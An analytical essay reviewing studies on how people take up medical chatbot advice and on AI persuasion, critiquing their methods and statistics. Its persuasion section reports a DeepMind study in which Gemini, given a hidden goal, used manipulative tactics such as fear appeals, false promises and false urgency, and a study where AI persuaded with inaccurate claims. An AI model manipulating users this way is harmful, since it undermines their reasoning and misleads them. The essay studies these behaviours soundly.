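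Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. In the gallstones scenario, one participant told Command R+ about stomach pain but left out where it was and how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion or reflux, according to AAP's *not a real doctor ai struggles to treat human patients*.

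### Refusing, overlooking and forgetting

Suppose GPT-4o mentions a haemorrhage and the participant doesn't list it. The participant may have rejected the suggestion because they thought a 20-year-old was too young to have one. But they may also have skimmed past the word or forgotten it by the time they answered. Or they may have taken it seriously but written down only the most likely condition, despite the instruction to name them all.

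We can't tell these apart from the trial's results, because it mainly compares what the chatbot mentioned with what the participant listed. The researchers asked some people to justify their choices, and two seemed to treat the chatbot as human. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". If anything, those comments suggest too much trust.

Other results also make widespread refusal less likely. People who reject a chatbot's advice presumably wouldn't recommend the chatbot, but Bean and colleagues found that the GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. The other two chatbot groups didn't differ significantly from the control group. We would also expect the near-random picking if participants had no good way to judge the suggestions, though it could also happen if they rejected suggestions for bad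 reasons.

The layout of an answer can make a correct point easy to overlook. *MedRedFlag* (2026) describes physicians' reviews of ten answers in which GPT-5 corrected a patient's false assumption. In three of them, the correction took up 5% or less of the text, and the rest often gave the practical information the patient had asked for. A warning about a haemorrhage could similarly be missed among tips for treating migraine. But the reviewers were physicians, so their reviews don't show how many patients would miss the correction.

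Some participants were probably sceptical. One deliberately held back information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. Bean and colleagues mention aversion to technology and bias against algorithms as possible reasons for the failures, but leave the question to future research. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. This evidence is mostly about intentions, and it contrasts with the British advice trial, in which most people who discussed health said they had followed GPT-4o's advice.

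A short memory test would separate refusal from the other explanations. After participants answered, researchers could show them a list of conditions, including some their chatbot had mentioned, and ask which ones they remembered from the chat. Participants who remembered the haemorrhage could explain why they had left it out, while those who didn't probably hadn't refused it, although people can forget both a suggestion and their reasons for rejecting it.

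The answer would affect how a chatbot should present the dangerous possibility. If people overlook it, the chatbot could put it first and say what to do about it. If they notice it but don't believe it, moving it to the top won't help much, and the chatbot would need to explain which of their symptoms point to it.

### When resistance does harm

Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were, so a correct warning would have pushed many of them towards the right judgement. Scepticism protects a shopper from a sponsored recommendation, but a real patient who dismisses or misses a correct warning may stay at home with a condition that needs hospital treatment.

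But people shouldn't accept everything chatbots say, either. About two thirds of the conditions the chatbots mentioned weren't on the doctors' lists. Even with the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the right course of action only 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. If participants had passed on every detail and then done exactly what the models recommended, their accuracy in choosing care would have risen from about 43% to only 56%.

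Resistance sometimes helped. Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms in one participant's scenario about renal colic, the pain caused by kidney stones, but the participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion. Following GPT-4o's advice to rest in a dark room would have harmed anyone with a haemorrhage.

A chatbot that was more persuasive but no more accurate would correct more users' mistakes, but it would also mislead more users when it was wrong. Users would benefit more from help in telling good suggestions from bad ones.

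Medical knowledge may provide some of that help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Their training may have helped them recognise a good suggestion or give the model a fuller description. But Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

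### Invented patients with nothing at stake

In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Dr Ethan Goh, who leads an AI research network at Stanford University, said that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. It is hard to say which way this would change the results. A real patient knows where the pain is without having to look it up, and can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover. But participants had a clear description that doctors helped write, while a patient may not think a stiff neck is worth mentioning.

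They also had no personal stake in the answer. The researchers paid them £2.25 each, and a bored participant might have typed one sentence and copied down the first condition the chatbot named. That could explain part of the loss between the conversation and the final answer. It explains less convincingly why the control group did better, since those participants had no more reason to try hard.

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their trial leaves out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. Fear might make a real patient read every word of the reply, or seize on the least frightening possibility. The researchers used invented cases to limit the risks to participants, and recommend more realistic tests only once chatbots do well on invented ones.

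Using a language model to play the patient is cheaper than recruiting people, but a developer who tested a chatbot only this way would greatly underestimate how often users miss its correct suggestions. When the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than the human participants did. The simulated patients also had trouble with different scenarios than people did.

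### Newer models and better interviews

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the model used in the trial. The spokesperson also said, based on OpenAI's own data, that its current models make far fewer mistakes on health questions and are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions should help when users leave out symptoms, but they won't necessarily help users recognise the right suggestion. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it's unclear whether real users would benefit.

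Newer products still give bad advice. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers gave the tool 60 cases written by clinicians, varied to produce 960 answers. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. No members of the public took part, so the test doesn't measure how many would have followed the advice, but in those emergencies, people who ignored it and went to hospital would have been better off.

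The best evidence on people with real symptoms comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Participants described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four always asked for more information, using either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions that the model chose.

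The researchers counted a chatbot's answer as accurate if its top five possibilities included the diagnosis that participants said they had received from a healthcare provider. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis. The four versions that gathered more information were 27.6% more accurate on average than the version that users led. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

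Breda and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so this is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out. The benefit appeared with people's own illnesses, which also answers part of the objection about invented patients.

The accuracy figures measure the chatbot's list, not what people took from it. A list of five possibilities may include the right one more often than a list of two, but be harder to choose from. The researchers surveyed participants two weeks later about diagnoses from healthcare providers. If they had also asked which of the five possibilities people remembered and what they had done about them, they could have measured how many correct suggestions people forgot or didn't act on after the interview.

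## Three experiments on changing opinions and commitments

People who discuss politics or school rules often start with an opinion to defend, unlike the people who judged an invented patient's symptoms. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, report that people barely changed their views when a chatbot argued against them, while the chatbot moved towards theirs. In the Google DeepMind study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues found that a chatbot changed beliefs more consistently than it changed actions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI changed political attitudes more than elite debaters did and raised more money than professional canvassers.

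These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured change in different ways and compared the chatbot with different alternatives.

### A debate in which the chatbot could change its mind

Jiang and colleagues recruited 266 American adults and gave each of them one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether apps should be allowed to sell people's precise location. Participants rated their agreement on a nine-point scale and explained why. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group read a fixed statement of the opposite view and could search the web. The second group debated GPT-4o, which began by strongly defending the opposite view, and the third debated a personalised version of it. Each debate lasted at least ten minutes and included at least five messages from the participant.

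Afterwards participants rated their agreement again, and the researchers asked GPT-4o for its own rating in light of the discussion. They converted all the ratings to a five-point scale and calculated how far each side had moved:

| Group | People | Average change in people's ratings | Average change in the chatbot's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 83 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
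| Personalised chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The groups add up to 249 people, although the paper gives the total as 259.

People who debated the standard chatbot changed their ratings by only 0.12 points more than the control group, which could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people largely kept their opinions while the chatbot gave way, usually by moving towards a neutral position.

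But their measure ignores direction. Someone who moves from 4 to 5 has become more convinced of their original view, and someone who moves from 4 to 3 has given ground, yet both count as a change of 1. The direction can be partly recovered from another result, the average distance between each participant's rating and the chatbot's. In the standard group this fell from 3.464 to 1.714. The chatbot's own movement explains at most 1.190 of the fall, so people must have contributed the rest:

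people's average movement towards the chatbot ≥ (3.464 − 1.714) − 1.190 = 0.56

That is 14% of the scale's full range. In the control group, the distance from the fixed statement grew by 0.02, so people who only read the statement moved away from it about as far as they moved towards it. The two groups have similar totals because the measure counts movement in both directions, even though the control group's movements cancel out. Judging by the spread of the scores, the difference in direction between the groups is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

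This calculation uses published averages, and Jiang and colleagues would need to report the direction of the changes to confirm it. But if the averages are right, the debates changed people's minds somewhat, and the study is poor evidence that people resist a chatbot's arguments.

### Why the chatbot gave way

The chatbot, GPT-4o, was instructed to start with a strong opinion but allowed to "evolve" its stance if the user made compelling points. Jiang and colleagues connect its change of opinion to sycophancy, but a model that changes its answer after a good argument isn't being sycophantic. To tell the difference, they would have to check whether bad arguments changed its opinion just as much. GPT-4o may also have moved back towards the balanced answer it would have given without an assigned opinion.

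The chatbot's final rating is only a rough measure of what it argued. In a sample of 50 final arguments, its rating matched the majority judgement of two people and GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, 66% of the time.

The personalised version had the participant's age, gender, education and job, a short self-description, and answers to some general questions on the subject. It also had the opinion and reasons they had just written down. It moved 0.29 points further than the standard version, while the difference for people was only 0.06. Jiang and colleagues say that personalisation clearly amplified the changes on both sides, but with about 80 people in each group, chance could plausibly explain the chatbot's difference. If that effect is real, it may have come from the participant's written reasons, which gave the chatbot an opposing argument before the debate began.

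The evidence on personal stories is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers write that such stories were the most likely to change either side's position. But according to GPT-4.1, which labelled the messages, GPT-4o shifted after 40% of messages with a personal story, 40% of those with an emotional appeal and 41% of those with a logical argument. In one debate where a story did precede a shift, a participant who supported compulsory community service described starting to volunteer because of a school requirement and coming to love it. GPT-4o replied that the story showed how a requirement can spark a passion, and moved closer to the participant's view.

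The chatbot also used stories, including ones that participants had told it. Participants rated 50% of these messages as persuasive, the highest share for any tactic. But their own position changed most often after the chatbot asked about relevant organisations or sources (83% of the time). These figures cover only the 73 people whose opinions had changed by the end, so they can't show which tactics failed with everyone else. The tactic labels may also be unstable. Jiang and colleagues name emotional appeals as participants' most common tactic in the version for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, but logical arguments in the other version.

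The chatbot's most common tactic was to ask what the participant thought. Any answer would count as an entailed turn, so a debate could have a high acceptance rate even if nobody changed their mind.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Google used the same methods for the results on manipulation in the model card it published with the model.

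The researchers treat any deliberate attempt to get around or weaken a person's reasoning as a harm in itself, even when it fails. They therefore measured how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how well it changed people's beliefs and actions.

Another language model searched the public policy conversations to measure how often Gemini used eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, attacks on other groups, false promises and false urgency. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal and instructions to use such tactics, and it used at least one in 30.3% of its replies. Others talked to a version that had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, and it still used at least one in 8.8% of its replies.

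The researchers measured success by asking people to rate their beliefs from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. To count as persuaded, people who started on the opposite side from the model had to cross the midpoint, and those who were neutral or already agreed had to move further in the model's direction.

In public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to manipulate, but the instruction made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions. It did lead more people to strengthen their beliefs in finance and to change sides in health. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether more frequent tactics explain the effects in finance and health. Their conclusion that frequency doesn't reliably predict success therefore rests mainly on the policy results.

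People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it cast doubt on their surroundings or attacked other groups. Appeals to fear and guilt may have provoked reactance, but the model may also have turned to them when people were already resisting. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did.

A change of belief may have come from the model's ordinary arguments rather than from manipulation. More than 90% of replies from the version given only a goal contained none of the eight tactics.

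The results for behaviour were less consistent than those for beliefs, and one of the clearest may partly reflect the change in beliefs. Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures for the side the model had argued for. Suppose 40% of people sign whichever petition they see. If the model raises the share of people on its side from 50% to 60%, the share of all participants who sign for that side rises from 20% to 24%, even though nobody has become more willing to sign a petition.

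Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios, which can't be converted into excess uptake without a baseline. An odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 10% to 18%, with excess uptake of 9%, or from 50% to 67%, with excess uptake of 33%. The appendix contains the underlying counts, but the control group read one-sided cards, so those counts wouldn't give an unsteered baseline.

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, fewer of them strengthened their beliefs, but more committed to an action. These comparisons combine the experimental conditions, and the policies and products also varied between countries, so they don't measure how much more effective the chatbot was in one country than in another.

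### Debaters, canvassers and a pound to give away

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a proposed British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The control group instead chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

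| Persuader | Number | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies for debate, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results.

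The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers assigned this restriction at random, so the result is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write, how quickly, or both.

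Hackenburg and colleagues think that the number of factual claims explains much of the advantage. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive. But the coached debaters did as well as the restricted AI with between four and five claims per conversation, a total implied by the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims, a rise of 54%. The debaters apparently persuaded more per claim, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

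Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much attitude change as accurate ones, and people were barely more likely to suspect dishonesty when a larger share of the claims was false.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants discussed the charity Save the Children with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for it. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased donations by an average of 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects is much more precise, at 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

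The AI raised the share of people who gave something by 6 percentage points, but it had a larger effect on how much donors gave. Calculating excess uptake requires the control group's level of giving, and the published effects are only differences from that level.

The canvassers were used to speaking to people, but in this experiment they had to type and could not paste in prepared text. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, which suits written conversation well. Claude raised more money than the canvassers by text, but it might not do so on a doorstep.

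### Why the findings differ

| | Jiang and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting views | Opposed to the chatbot's | Opposed, neutral or in agreement | Opposed, neutral or in agreement |
| Model's instructions | Defend an opinion, but change it if convinced | Pursue a hidden goal, with or without manipulative tactics | Persuade by giving information |
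| Length | At least ten minutes and five messages | At least five exchanges | Typically 14 minutes and six exchanges, or slightly less for donations |
| Outcome | Size of opinion change in either direction | Belief change towards the goal, and several actions | Attitude change towards the policy, and donations |
| Comparison | A statement of the opposite view | Cards mostly favouring one side | A neutral conversation, and human persuaders |

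The comparison group probably matters most. If an argument moves people 8 points when they read it and 13 points in conversation, comparing the two gives an effect of 5 points, while comparing the conversation with a neutral control gives 13. Jiang et al. and Akbulut et al. measured what conversation adds to one-sided reading. The 13 points in the British experiments also include the effect of the arguments themselves.

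The outcome measure explains much of the remaining contrast with the American debates, because an average that ignores direction hides persuasion. Participants in those debates moved towards the chatbot's position by 14% of the scale, close to the 13 points out of 100 in the British experiments. The similarity may be partly luck, because the American study was small and its participants all started on the side opposite the chatbot's.

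Conversation length is an unlikely explanation, since people in all three studies had a similar number of exchanges. The models' responses differed much more. GPT-4o asked probing questions and could concede, while the models in the British experiments kept supplying facts for their side.

The instructions may also explain why Claude raised donations in Britain but Gemini did not in the DeepMind study. Claude asked for donations to a well-known charity, so like the shopping assistant, it argued for the choice that the researchers measured. Gemini argued about a policy, and participants could then donate to an unfamiliar organisation that shared their view. Someone can accept an argument about farm subsidies without wanting to give money to a campaign group.

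The studies deliberately varied only some of these differences. Akbulut and colleagues varied the instructions, but both versions of their model had a goal. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders and with a neutral conversation. They also varied how much the AI could write, but not the number of exchanges. Jiang and colleagues varied whether people debated or read, and whether the chatbot had personal information. No study randomly varied the strength of people's prior views or whether the model could change its own position. Two studies measured both opinions and actions, but neither tested whether the same instructions work better for one than for the other.

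### Prior commitment

People tend to look for reasons to keep beliefs they care about and to argue against reasons to give them up, a tendency psychologists call motivated reasoning. Jiang and colleagues cite decades of research in which weak opinions shift fairly easily, while moral beliefs and beliefs tied to a person's identity are much harder to change. Their own participants started with firm views, on average 3.5 points from the chatbot's position out of a possible 4. They had also just written down their reasons, which may have made it harder to back down.

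The DeepMind study offers mixed evidence on commitment. Its investment funds and food supplements were invented, so participants could not have been attached to them beforehand. The model had its strongest effects in finance, as one would expect if weak commitment makes people easier to persuade. But it had its weakest effects in health, where the products were just as unfamiliar. Besides the unusually effective cards, one reason may be that participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health.

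In the British experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who agreed less with the policy at the start. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. This doesn't show that committed opponents are the easiest to persuade, because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale, and someone can disagree with a policy without caring much about it. The debaters had also chosen policies they expected to be persuasive on, which may have excluded the ones people are most stubborn about.

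Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Some of those who switched may have moved only from 48 to 52 on the scale. Others might have crossed the midpoint without being persuaded, since people don't always give the same rating twice.

Most of the change didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the researchers could not detect that those who had talked to the AI gave more of it than the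 control group did.
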